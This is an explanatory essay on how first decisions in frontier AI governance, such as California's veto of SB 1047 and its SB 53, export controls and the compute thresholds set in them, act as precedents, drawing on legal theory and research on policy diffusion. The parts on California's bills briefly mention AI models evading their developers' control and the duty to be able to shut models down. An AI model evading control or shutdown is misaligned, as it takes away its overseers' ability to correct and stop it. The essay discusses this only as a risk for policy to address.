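# Precedent-setting first decisions in frontier AI governance

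## What makes a decision about frontier AI a precedent?

Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, executive orders and official agreements that apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The field is young. The United States issued its first general rules restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT appeared, and California enacted the first US state law written specifically for frontier models in September 2025. Officials therefore often have to decide questions that nobody has decided before, and officials elsewhere look at how they did it.

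The immediate and later consequences of such a decision can differ greatly in size. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier models. The veto changed nothing for AI companies, since the duties never took effect. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), Newsom's veto statement led to an expert working group, whose report recommended practices for regulators, and a narrower bill, SB 53, passed the next year. When he signed it, Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

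A letter that the US Commerce Department sent to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in April 2025 added little as a model for later decisions, despite its financial effect. It told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to about $5.5 billion. But the department had already used the same kind of letter on two more powerful Nvidia chips in August 2022, and in July 2025 Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume.

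### Direct effect, precedent value and first-of-kind decisions

A decision's direct effect is what it changes for the people and firms it applies to. The veto had no direct effect, while the H20 letter's direct effect amounted to billions of dollars. A decision's precedent value is the good or harm it does by influencing later decisions.

The difference a first decision makes depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose ten legislatures adopt the same numerical threshold as the first law on a subject, and six of them would have picked that number anyway. The first law then deserves credit, or blame if the number was a bad one, for only four of the adoptions. Counting similar laws can therefore overstate a law's precedent value. It can also understate it, because lawmakers who see a rule go wrong and write the opposite have been influenced too.

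A first-of-kind decision is the first time an authority uses a given rule, power or refusal on a given kind of problem. The H20 letter doesn't meet this definition. Applying the definition depends on how broadly one reads "kind", a difficulty courts have long faced. *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a British case in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. That decision could be read as covering beverages, consumable goods, or anything that can injure people if its maker is careless. Similarly, SB 53 can be read as a precedent for regulating very large models, for states acting where Congress has not, or for disclosure duties in general. A judge has to settle the level of generality by reading the earlier court's reasoning,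 while a legislator in another state can pick whichever reading suits.

One reason a first decision can matter more than later ones is that equipment, investment and habit make it hard to reverse. The political theorist Langdon Winner made this argument about technology in a 1980 essay, writing that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" a technology is introduced. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites the essay as the reason for studying the US Senate's early AI hearings. The argument applies only partly to law, because a legislature can repeal a statute far more easily than an engineer can remove a dam. It applies best where firms have spent money on complying, or where other governments have based their own rules on the same text.

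### Binding and persuasive precedent

Lawyers distinguish two ways in which an earlier decision can count. One is as a binding precedent, which later decision-makers must follow. In the United States and England, lower courts cannot overrule the decisions of the courts above them, though they may distinguish an earlier decision by pointing to a relevant difference in the facts and ruling more narrowly. A judge must follow a binding precedent even if she thinks it was wrong. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer stresses this point in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, because it makes following precedent quite unlike being persuaded by a good comparison. Edmundson (2008), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, uses Schauer's term and calls a precedent a "content-independent" reason, meaning that its force comes from the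 fact of the earlier decision, whatever that decision's merits.

A persuasive precedent is one that later decision-makers may follow or ignore. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an earlier decision can be good evidence of the right answer because of who made it, who argued it, and how much evidence and time they had. A legislator considering borrowing from California has reason to look at the same factors in California's decision.

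Almost all decisions about frontier AI are at most persuasive precedents outside the jurisdiction that made them. SB 53 binds the developers it covers, but it places no duty on lawmakers in New York or Brussels. Formal legal force is a poor guide to influence here. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 1047, which never became law, inspired both SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The next section discusses how a text without legal authority can have such effects through learning, imitation and pressure.

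### Deciding for tomorrow's cases

In "Precedent" (1987), Schauer considered what today's decision will require of later ones, while most writing on precedent is about what past decisions require now. In a passage quoted in Waldron's *Stare Decisis and the Rule of Law* (2012), Schauer wrote, "Today is not only yesterday's tomorrow; it is also tomorrow's yesterday." Someone who knows that others will cite a decision has to think about those people while making it.

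Suppose a small AI developer asks a regulator for an extra month to file a safety report. The developer is careful and the delay is harmless, so on these facts alone the regulator should agree. But every developer in a similar position will cite the extension, so the regulator is in effect deciding whether to give all of them an extra month. It may therefore have to refuse a request that it should have granted if no one else would cite it. This is true even if precedent isn't binding, as long as the regulator expects the decision to be cited and expects the citation to have some influence.

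Waldron complains that Schauer "did not do much with this" idea, and tries to build on it by starting with the judge who sets the precedent. In Waldron's view, the rule of law already requires that judge to decide by a general norm, so that the ruling is not a one-off. Governors and agencies have more freedom to act case by case, but they usually give reasons. Schauer (2006) argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* that even a bare reason is more general than the decision it explains, and so has some influence on later cases. A veto can be a precedent partly because the veto message gives reasons.

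The same article warns that first decisions can serve this purpose badly. The case at hand may be unlike most of the cases the resulting rule will govern, and its vividness makes that hard to notice. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, sorts the errors Schauer has in mind into three: easily recalled facts crowd out background probabilities, people anchor on a particular figure and adjust too little from it, and the first framing of an issue hides other concerns. Schauer's remedy is to decide the first case narrowly and put off general rules until more cases have come in.

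Sherwin accepts much of this but thinks courts partly correct for it by consulting earlier decisions, which widens the judge's view beyond the parties in the room. Neither author offers data. But if Sherwin is right, this correction works least well for the first decision of its kind, when judges have only analogies from other fields to consult. Legislatures escape some of these pressures because they need not decide a particular dispute, but Schauer grants that striking events can mislead them too. They also can't easily follow the advice to rule narrowly, because a statute is a general rule from the day it passes. A law drafted with today's few large developers in mind will apply to whoever trains frontier models later.

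### What later decision-makers can take

Later officials rarely adopt a first decision whole. They can take parts of it:

- A definition. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that can be adapted to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and counts the computation used in later fine-tuning toward the total.
- A threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The number survived in SB 53.
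- A legal tool. The Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia are "is informed" letters, which impose an export licence requirement on a named company at once, without public rulemaking. The August 2022 letter showed that the tool worked on AI chips.
- A claimed power. In January 2025 the same department issued a rule under which export-control law would reach the weights of some advanced models, meaning the numbers that a model learns in training. It dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but it had put the claim on record.
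- A procedure. Under SB 53 the California Department of Technology recommends updates to key definitions, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them. Earlier drafts let the attorney general make those changes directly.
- A refusal to act. The veto of SB 1047 gave other governors an example of a large technology state turning down a frontier AI bill, along with reasons they could repeat.

These parts can be copied separately. The figure of 10^26 triggered confidential reports to the US government in one setting and public disclosure in another, so a lawmaker can copy the number without copying either duty. Some parts also received more thought than others at the start. A drafter may choose a number as a placeholder, and a later drafter may mistake it for a considered judgement.

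### Which decisions deserve a broad review?

A first decision that may be reused many times seems to deserve more care than its direct effect would justify. But care takes time, and officials can't study everything. In a 1967 article, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a way to ration that care, which he called mixed scanning.

Etzioni was reacting to two older accounts of policymaking. In the rational-comprehensive account, officials rank their goals, examine the alternatives and all their consequences, and choose the best. Critics replied that nobody has enough information or time to do this. In the incremental account, associated with the political scientist Charles Lindblom, officials compare a few options close to existing policy, take a small step, and correct it as problems appear. *Policy Adoption*, a textbook chapter on these theories, says incrementalism reduces the risks of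 acting under uncertainty but offers no guidance in a crisis or during major policy changes.

Mixed scanning combines the two. Etzioni (2016), in *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations*, describes a hierarchy in which "higher-order, fundamental decision-making" sets the direction, while incremental decisions prepare for the fundamental ones or work out their details. Etzioni illustrated this with a weather satellite system. Filming the whole sky in fine detail would produce more data than analysts could handle, and filming only the places where storms formed recently would miss a storm somewhere new. Mixed scanning instead uses a wide-angle camera for the whole sky and a second camera to zoom in wherever the first shows something that needs a closer look. The method can still miss trouble that only the detailed camera would have caught.

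Dutch arts funding suggests that the broad part is hard to protect. From 1988 the culture minister had to publish a general statement of cultural aims every four years and base grants on it. Blokland (1993), in *Planning in Dutch cultural policy*, describes the 1992 round, when an advisory council issued 1,040 pages on 316 grant applications. Institutions that stood to lose their funding dominated the public discussion, and the minister's statement contained little about the fundamental values it was meant to address. This is only one episode in arts funding, but a few well-organised companies affected by an AI bill could easily dominate the debate over it in the same way.

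Blokland also reports the objection that incrementalism wrongly suggests small steps always have limited consequences and leave decision-makers free to change course. A small step that others copy may have large consequences and be hard to reverse. Etzioni's fundamental decisions are few and usually easy to recognise, as in the textbook's example of a declaration of war. A reporting threshold or a veto looks routine by comparison, and an official who sorted decisions only by their direct effects would leave both to step-by-step adjustment.

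Should high precedent value move a decision into the first group, the one that gets a broad review? The argument for doing so is that such a decision sets the frame for many later ones, which is what makes a decision fundamental in Etzioni's sense. Against it, almost every decision about frontier AI is new under some description, and if all of them qualified there would be nothing left to ration. Officials would need to tell in advance which decisions others will reuse, and a long review has costs of its own when the technology is moving quickly. The answer depends on the record of these main decisions:

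| Date | Decision-maker | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US Commerce Department | Issues the first general rules restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | President Biden | Orders developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| August 2024 | European Union | Brings the AI Act into force, with special duties for the most capable general-purpose models |
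| September 2024 | Governor Newsom, California | Vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | US Commerce Department | Claims export-control power over some model weights; drops the rule in May |
| April 2025 | US Commerce Department | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 sales to China |
| July 2025 | European Commission | Publishes a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | Governor Newsom, California | Signs SB 53 |
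| December 2025 | Governor Hochul, New York | Signs the RAISE Act |
| June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Applies export controls to a company's AI models |

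## How can a decision that binds no one else shape later ones?

Policies often spread between jurisdictions that have no authority over each other, a process political scientists call policy diffusion. First decisions about frontier AI can influence later ones in at least six ways, and each depends on conditions that may not hold.

### Borrowed research and drafting

Legislators who write a frontier AI law from scratch have to find technical advisers, decide which models to cover, hear from companies and check the wording against existing law. Once one legislature has done this, its statute and expert reports are public, and the next can start from them. *Information Acquisition under Persuasive Precedent versus Binding Precedent* (Chen and Eraslan, 2016) models a similar effect in courts, where a judge who is free to ignore an earlier ruling can still use what the earlier judge's investigation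 found.

The shortcut fails if nobody did the investigation, and later drafters may not check. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) gives the example of someone who knows only that peyote is illegal, and who can reasonably guess that Congress asked experts and found the drug dangerous. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. It makes sense for a busy person, but if each legislature reasons this way about the one before, ten similar laws may rest on a single investigation. Volokh conjectures that the heuristic has the most effect when the question looks complex, few people already feel strongly about it, and the public trusts the lawmakers. Frontier AI is complex, but the companies and advocacy groups that follow it closely already have firm views.

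Borrowers also choose from what they happen to have seen. States often copy their neighbours, perhaps because legislators think nearby laws will suit them better, or because they hear more about those laws. Cruz and Pereira, in *Why are Politicians More Likely to Learn From Neighbors?*, tried to separate these explanations by looking at cases where politicians near and far received the same information. In one experiment, 1,103 German councillors and mayors were invited to a climate policy webinar by either a German or a British local politician, chosen at random. The sender's country made no difference to their interest. In another, 6,713 local representatives in the US received an identical email about an immigration programme in Salt Lake County. Those who lived closer were no more interested, and if anything less.

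The results suggest that neighbours copy each other mainly because they hear about each other, although the study measured interest in a webinar, not the passing of laws. If so, a well-publicised law would have an advantage whatever its quality. A trial in Ireland found a similar effect. Law students wrote more than 150 Wikipedia articles on Irish Supreme Court decisions, and the researchers published some of them and held back the rest. According to Popular Science's *A new study shows how judges in Ireland used Wikipedia*, having an article raised a decision's citations by more than 20%.

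### Companies that prefer one rule

A company that has already paid to comply with a strict rule may want its competitors to pay too. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car emission standards. Federal law lets California set stricter limits than the national ones and lets other states adopt California's. The California market was too large for carmakers to abandon, so they had to build cleaner cars for it. Once they had done so, they lost little if other places adopted the same limits, and they could gain an advantage over rivals who had not adapted.

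Anu Bradford, a law professor, set out a related theory in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both titled *The Brussels Effect*. First, companies that sell in the EU follow its rules everywhere, even before other governments have acted, because one version of a product is cheaper to make than two. Then the same companies ask their home governments for similar rules, so that rivals who sell only at home lose their cost advantage. Bradford lists five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the expertise to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. And companies must find it impractical or too costly to treat markets differently.

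The last condition matters a lot for AI. If California law makes a developer publish a safety plan, people in Brussels and Delhi can read it too, and the developer gains little by writing a second plan for them. But a developer can comply with a ban on a feature by switching it off only where the ban applies. Hardware makers can also sell different products in different markets. Nvidia, for example, designed the H20 for China to fit within US export limits.

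Companies that want a single rule may not want it to be the first one. They can ask a national legislature for a weaker law that overrides state laws, and those that have spent little on compliance have the most reason to do so. Neither theory can explain the influence of a vetoed bill, because no company had to comply with it.

### The first number on the table

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate with each other. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such answers focal points, which people choose because they expect others to choose them. Bargainers do the same when both sides would prefer any of several outcomes to no deal.

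A compute threshold can easily become a focal point, because few people can explain why 10^26 operations is a better line than twice that. A negotiator can defend the existing number by pointing to its earlier use, but has to justify a new one. A focal point loses influence when a second one appears, though. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. That is a tenth of the American figure, so a third government has two obvious numbers to choose from.

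Anchoring on a familiar figure, one of the errors Schauer warned about, also favours the existing number. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, by Jeffrey Rachlinski, Andrew Wistrich and Chris Guthrie, draws on studies of more than 600 trial judges in three countries. In a summary for the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they describe the influence of anchors as erratic and say that offering a rival number doesn't help much, because people settle on one of the two.

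Research cited in the same summary suggests that reasonable anchors sway people more than unreasonable ones. But *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China* (Chen and Li, 2018) cites an experiment in which a roll of the dice moved German lawyers' sentencing decisions as much as a relevant number did. A threshold from an existing law looks reasonable, so it should have some influence whether or not reasonableness matters. However, these experiments tested individuals making quick decisions, while a legislature argues over a bill for months, with lobbyists pressing for other figures.

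### Increasing returns

Winner saw that early choices in technology make it harder to change course later, which social scientists call path dependence. The political scientist Paul Pierson brought the idea into the study of politics in a much-cited 2000 article, *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. One of Pierson's illustrations is an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but at a different level in each run of the experiment. If the first ball is red, the expected final share of red is two-thirds, and if it is black, one-third. By the hundredth draw, the colour of the ball changes the expected share by only about one percentage point.

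Pierson took from the economist Brian Arthur four reasons why real choices can behave like this. They apply to AI law fairly directly:

- Set-up costs are high. A state that has staffed an office to receive safety reports would waste money by switching to a different system.
- People get better at using what they have, as company lawyers do with a familiar statute.
- A rule becomes more useful when others use it too, for example because one report can satisfy several governments.
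- People act on what they expect to last. Developers who think a definition will survive will organise their records around it.

Pierson argued that early decisions are more likely to shape later ones in politics than in markets, because voters and officials often can't tell which policy caused a bad result, and whoever holds power can change the rules to stay in power. In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) applies the idea to new AI institutions, arguing that they are hard to change once they exist and that governments surprised by events often use existing institutions and legal texts because that is quicker than creating new ones.

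None of this applies when people have invested little in the first choice. Biden's 2023 reporting order required little investment, which made it easier to revoke. Its threshold of 10^26 operations survived because reusing it took no effort.

### A power that officials have used once

Justice Robert Jackson gave the best-known warning about this in his dissent from a wartime case, *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). The US Supreme Court had upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had stayed in an area from which the army had excluded people of Japanese ancestry. Jackson wrote that a military order, even an unconstitutional one, is unlikely to outlast the emergency. But once a court explains why the Constitution allows the order, he argued, the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later authority that can plausibly claim an urgent need. He added that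 each repetition embeds the principle more deeply and extends it to new purposes.

Jackson worried more about a court's justification for an act than about the act itself. On this view, an agency that uses a new power quietly does less lasting damage than a court that approves it with reasons. The later history of *Korematsu* is hard to interpret. In 2018 the Supreme Court called the decision gravely wrong, but in the same ruling it upheld President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had repeated the logic of *Korematsu*.

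Volokh breaks the "slippery slope" into separate processes. He uses the term for any case where decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that others will later choose B, which you oppose. His main example is whether gun registration could lead to confiscation:

- Registration makes confiscation cheaper, because the police know which homes to search. It may also give them the legal grounds to search.
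- People may come to see gun ownership as a privilege that the government grants.
- Each step may look too small to be worth fighting.
- A win may give supporters of gun control political momentum.
- If registering is a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, and fewer voters will oppose the next law.

Volokh finds only the cost and search-law routes plausible for guns, but his list of routes is useful for other policies too. A rule that makes developers report large training runs gives the government a record of who is doing them, which would make a later licensing rule cheaper to enforce even if nobody's opinion of licensing had changed. Officials who have already used export controls on chips have staff and procedures ready when they consider controlling models, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

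An earlier decision also helps officials resist pressure. The law review article *Precedent as Permission* argues that precedent helps judges resist political pressure even when it doesn't constrain them, because they can point to what others have decided. An agency head facing an angry company can do the same.

Officials may also read the first use more broadly than originally intended. Volokh imagines a city that installs cameras to photograph drivers who run red lights. Some people will conclude that the government may photograph lawbreakers, and others that it may record anyone in public. As people forget the original debate, advocates of wider surveillance can cite the cameras as precedent for the broader principle.

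These slopes are not inevitable. Volokh concedes that they would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time and had preferences that ran along a single scale, because an unpopular B would stay unpopular whether or not A had passed. A first step can also make the second less likely. Fear of slippage may lead swing voters to block a good policy because of what might follow it. One of Volokh's suggestions is to pass A as part of a compromise that gives each side something, so that neither gains momentum. The article relies on legal cases and hypotheticals and does not estimate how often slippage happens.

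### What a defeat teaches

When a bill fails, its sponsors learn who opposed it and which provisions drew objections. If a governor vetoes it, he or she may explain in the veto message what would have been acceptable. The sponsors can then drop the contested provisions and try again, and legislators elsewhere can leave them out without first having a bill of their own fail. US health reform followed this pattern. After President Clinton's plan collapsed in 1994, the Democrats who drafted the Affordable Care Act in 2009 made early deals with drug companies and hospitals and left most employer insurance in place.

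A defeat has many possible causes, and drafters who see only the result may cut a provision that didn't hurt the bill and keep the one that caused the defeat. A governor's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and even honest reasons may not apply in a state with different companies and a different legislature. Volokh's political momentum also applies to losses, so legislators who see a bill fail may conclude that its supporters are weak and leave the subject alone.

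### Do judges respond to rulings they can ignore?

Judges are easier to study than legislators, because researchers can choose at random who sees an earlier ruling. Chen and Li did this in 2015 with 407 Chinese judges, who read an invented case in which a woman killed her abusive boyfriend after living with him for three months. National guidance allows a lighter sentence for victims of "long-term" abuse. About half the judges also read that a court in Henan province, which had no authority over them, had been lenient in a similar case where the couple had lived together for two months.

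Among judges who saw the Henan ruling, 161 of 203 (79%) thought the leniency provision applied, compared with 145 of 204 (71%) of the others. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.026). The ruling changed how judges read a vague phrase, but the sentences they gave were no shorter on average. It had much the same effect on law students, so professional loyalty to other courts probably doesn't explain the effect. Chen and Li note that "two months" may simply have served as an anchor.

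Other experiments found even less effect from precedent. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than those facts. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, although the judges discussed it in their written reasons. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, ran a version with 299 judges from seven countries and could barely detect an effect.

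Precedent may still influence decisions, because small laboratory studies may be poor at detecting legal influence of any kind. Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case, varied the governing law itself, and found at best weak evidence that even this mattered. Outside the laboratory, Frankenreiter and colleagues, in *Judicial Compliance in District Courts*, found that US district courts were 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule the way a higher court had just ruled, though this result covers only the influence of higher courts on those below them.

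A non-binding ruling probably has a modest effect on judges and matters most when the question is new and the wording vague, as with many questions about frontier AI. Legislators may respond more strongly than judges because they can look for a text to copy, but none of these experiments tested them. Citation counts can also mislead, because people can discuss a precedent at length without being influenced by it, as the judges' written reasons show.

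### Influence or coincidence?

Diffusion is hard to measure outside the laboratory because similar practices may have been copied or developed independently. Francis Galton raised this problem in the 1880s, when he asked how many of the societies in the anthropologist Edward Tylor's study of marriage customs had developed their customs on their own. Similarly, two states may have the same law because one copied the other, because both copied an advocacy group's model bill, or because each reached the same answer alone.

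DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, study 602 state policies adopted since the 1950s. For each state that has not yet adopted a policy, they measure whether the states most like it have adopted it unusually often. Suppose 16 states have a policy. If 5 of them are among the 15 nearest to the state in question, about as many as chance would produce, the measure is close to zero. If 10 of them are, it is close to its maximum of 1. They build similar measures for demographics, Republican vote share and party control of the state government, then estimate how well each predicts the next adoption.

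Geography has been a steady predictor, with a coefficient of 0.36 in the 1970s and 0.42 in the 2010s. The coefficient for vote share rose from 0.10 to 0.48 over the same period. By the 2010s, adoption by other states under the same party was the strongest predictor for states where one party controlled the whole government, with a coefficient of 0.64. An effect of that size would raise a 5% chance of adopting a policy in a given year to about 9% if similar states had clearly adopted it.

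DellaVigna and Kim also simulate the spread of a policy that California introduces. Under the patterns of the 1990s, the policy spreads through the West and to some similar states elsewhere, such as Florida. Under those of the 2010s, it spreads mostly to the Northeast, Oregon and Washington, while Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it. If AI laws spread like other state laws, California's example should have the most influence in states that Democrats control.

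DellaVigna and Kim stress that none of this proves that one state influenced another. States under the same party might pass similar laws because their voters want similar things. But when DellaVigna and Kim controlled for voters' policy views and for migration between states, the coefficient on party control barely moved, from 0.58 to 0.55, which counts against that explanation. They also found that, since 1990, states where one party has just gained full control have become about two percentage points more likely to adopt policies that lean the new government's way than ones that lean the other way. This is good evidence that parties matter, but a national party or a lobbyist could produce the same pattern without any state learning from another.

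Researchers don't fully agree on the trends either. Mallinson (2021), in *Who Are Your Neighbors?*, finds that the influence of bordering states has declined, while ideological similarity has stayed fairly stable as a predictor. DellaVigna and Kim find that the influence of geography has held steady while that of politics has grown.

The judge experiments are useful despite their small size because random assignment avoids Galton's problem. Frankenreiter and colleagues found random assignment occurring naturally. Courts assign judges to appeals at random, so chance partly decides how a higher court rules, and lower courts' later decisions can't have influenced the assignment. Nobody assigns AI laws to states at random, so researchers have to rely on dates, documents and wording. A bill introduced before California acted can't have copied California's final text. Testimony or drafting notes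 may name a source. Shared wording is stronger evidence when it is arbitrary, such as an odd definition or a repeated mistake, because two drafters are unlikely to invent it separately. A sensible provision, such as a duty to report accidents, is much weaker evidence. Even an arbitrary detail may have more than one possible source. For example, a state bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations could have taken it from SB 53 or from Biden's executive order.

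## What did California establish by vetoing SB 1047 and passing SB 53?

Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, wrote two frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first on 29 September 2024 and signed the second exactly a year later. Because the author, the governor and most of the companies involved stayed the same, the two texts give unusually direct evidence of how a first decision shaped the next one.

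### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) describes the bill's main requirements. Developers would have had to publish and follow a safety protocol, take "reasonable care" not to cause or enable catastrophes such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and be able to shut down any model still under their control. Outside auditors would have checked their safety work every year.

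Reasonable care is an old standard from negligence law. If you injure someone by being less careful than a sensible person would be, you are liable for their losses. AI developers already owe this duty, so Kohler and Klaus think the bill mostly spelled out an existing obligation. The bill's new part would have let the state act before anyone got hurt, for example by taking a company to court for refusing to test its model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation.

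The bill had wide support in the Legislature. The Senate first passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to the website California Compute, and both houses approved an amended version in late August. By then Wiener had made concessions, such as removing the threat of perjury charges.

### The case for and against

Supporters argued that the bill would require little of companies that kept their word. Most leading developers had already promised to test their models, at the White House in 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. A law would make those promises harder to abandon under commercial pressure. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that Wiener also wanted to break what he saw as a habit of waiting for technology to do harm and then lamenting it. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have covered, warned that serious misuse might be only one to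 three years away. That warning has held up fairly well, since two years later Newsom cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI as a reason for new rules.

Critics replied that nobody yet knew what careful development of a frontier model looked like. A company can revise a voluntary promise that turns out to be a bad idea, but under SB 1047 a court might have decided afterwards whether the company had been careful enough, with no settled practice to judge it against. Critics also thought mandatory audits would keep a young field from moving past its first guesses.

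The bill's effect on open models was also disputed. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download and alter them, and the developer can't recall the copies. Opponents feared that companies would stop releasing weights to avoid being held responsible for what others did with them. Supporters said the amendments had largely dealt with this, and the shutdown duty in the final bill applied only to models the developer still controlled. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill, and said in its statement on the veto that it would have put the state's position as the global hub of innovation at "tremendous risk".

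Both sides also argued about the example California would set. Opponents warned of overlapping state rules on a subject that belonged partly to the federal government because it touched national security. Supporters saw California's influence as a reason to act. Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group and co-sponsor of the bill, wrote in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had given up the country's best chance for guardrails on AI. Neither side seems to have doubted that others would copy California, and the veto didn't end that influence. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, expected legislators elsewhere to copy the bill or do something similar in their next session.

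### Newsom's reasons

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill classified models by cost and computation rather than risk. He argued that a small, specialised model might be more dangerous than a huge one, and that regulating only the huge ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system doing something basic would have faced the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

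These objections imply conflicting changes to the bill. If small models can be just as dangerous as large ones, a better law would cover more developers. But Newsom's worry about curtailing innovation suggests covering fewer developers or requiring less of them. A legislator who wanted to satisfy him could not tell from the veto message which change to make.

The veto message is clearer about what Newsom did not object to. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He also rejected the argument that California had no role in regulating potential national security risks, so the veto does not support leaving frontier AI to Congress. He called for safety protocols and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors, and he did not criticise the shutdown duty, the audits or the reasonable care standard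 by name.

### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help California develop guardrails based on evidence. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the bill's supporters had some reason to expect a report that favoured lighter rules.

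The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, took public comments until 8 April, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on 17 June. The report drew on empirical research, historical cases and simulations. In the final version, the group noted that evidence had grown since the March draft that AI could help novices make weapons and that developers could lose control of their models. This change within three months made it harder to justify waiting for the evidence to settle.

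The report set out eight principles. They included more transparency about how companies design and train models, and independent assessment of the harm those models might do (Swift, 2025, *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*). The group also recommended protecting whistleblowers and setting up a system for reporting incidents. It considered training computation the most attractive cost-based measure for setting thresholds, but thought it usually worked best in combination with other measures. This advice was useful, but it consisted mostly of principles for designing policy. Newsom's main objection seemed to call for evidence of how dangerous a model of a given size is, which the report did not provide.

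The timing of amendments suggests that the report very probably influenced SB 53's transparency duties, although Wiener could have found similar ones in his own vetoed bill. He introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate first passed it on 28 May, before the final report came out. It then contained whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster also included in SB 1047. Wiener added the main duties to publish safety information in July, a few weeks after the report, and amendments on 5 September gave the bill its final form. The Assembly passed it on 12 September with 59 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 votes to 8.

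### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 divides developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model above the 10^26 threshold. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a large company can't avoid the heavier duties.

Developers in both tiers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help someone make a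 weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they test for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights from theft and respond to incidents. The framework doesn't have to meet a particular standard of safety. As a California Assembly committee analysis put it, SB 53 "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could in principle comply with the law by publishing an undemanding plan and following it.

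Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers in both tiers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers that break the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The attorney general enforces the penalties.

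| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models or developers covered | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Computation test kept, cost test replaced |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Kept |
| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Required | Not required | Dropped |
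| Ability to shut down models | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year | Not required | Dropped |
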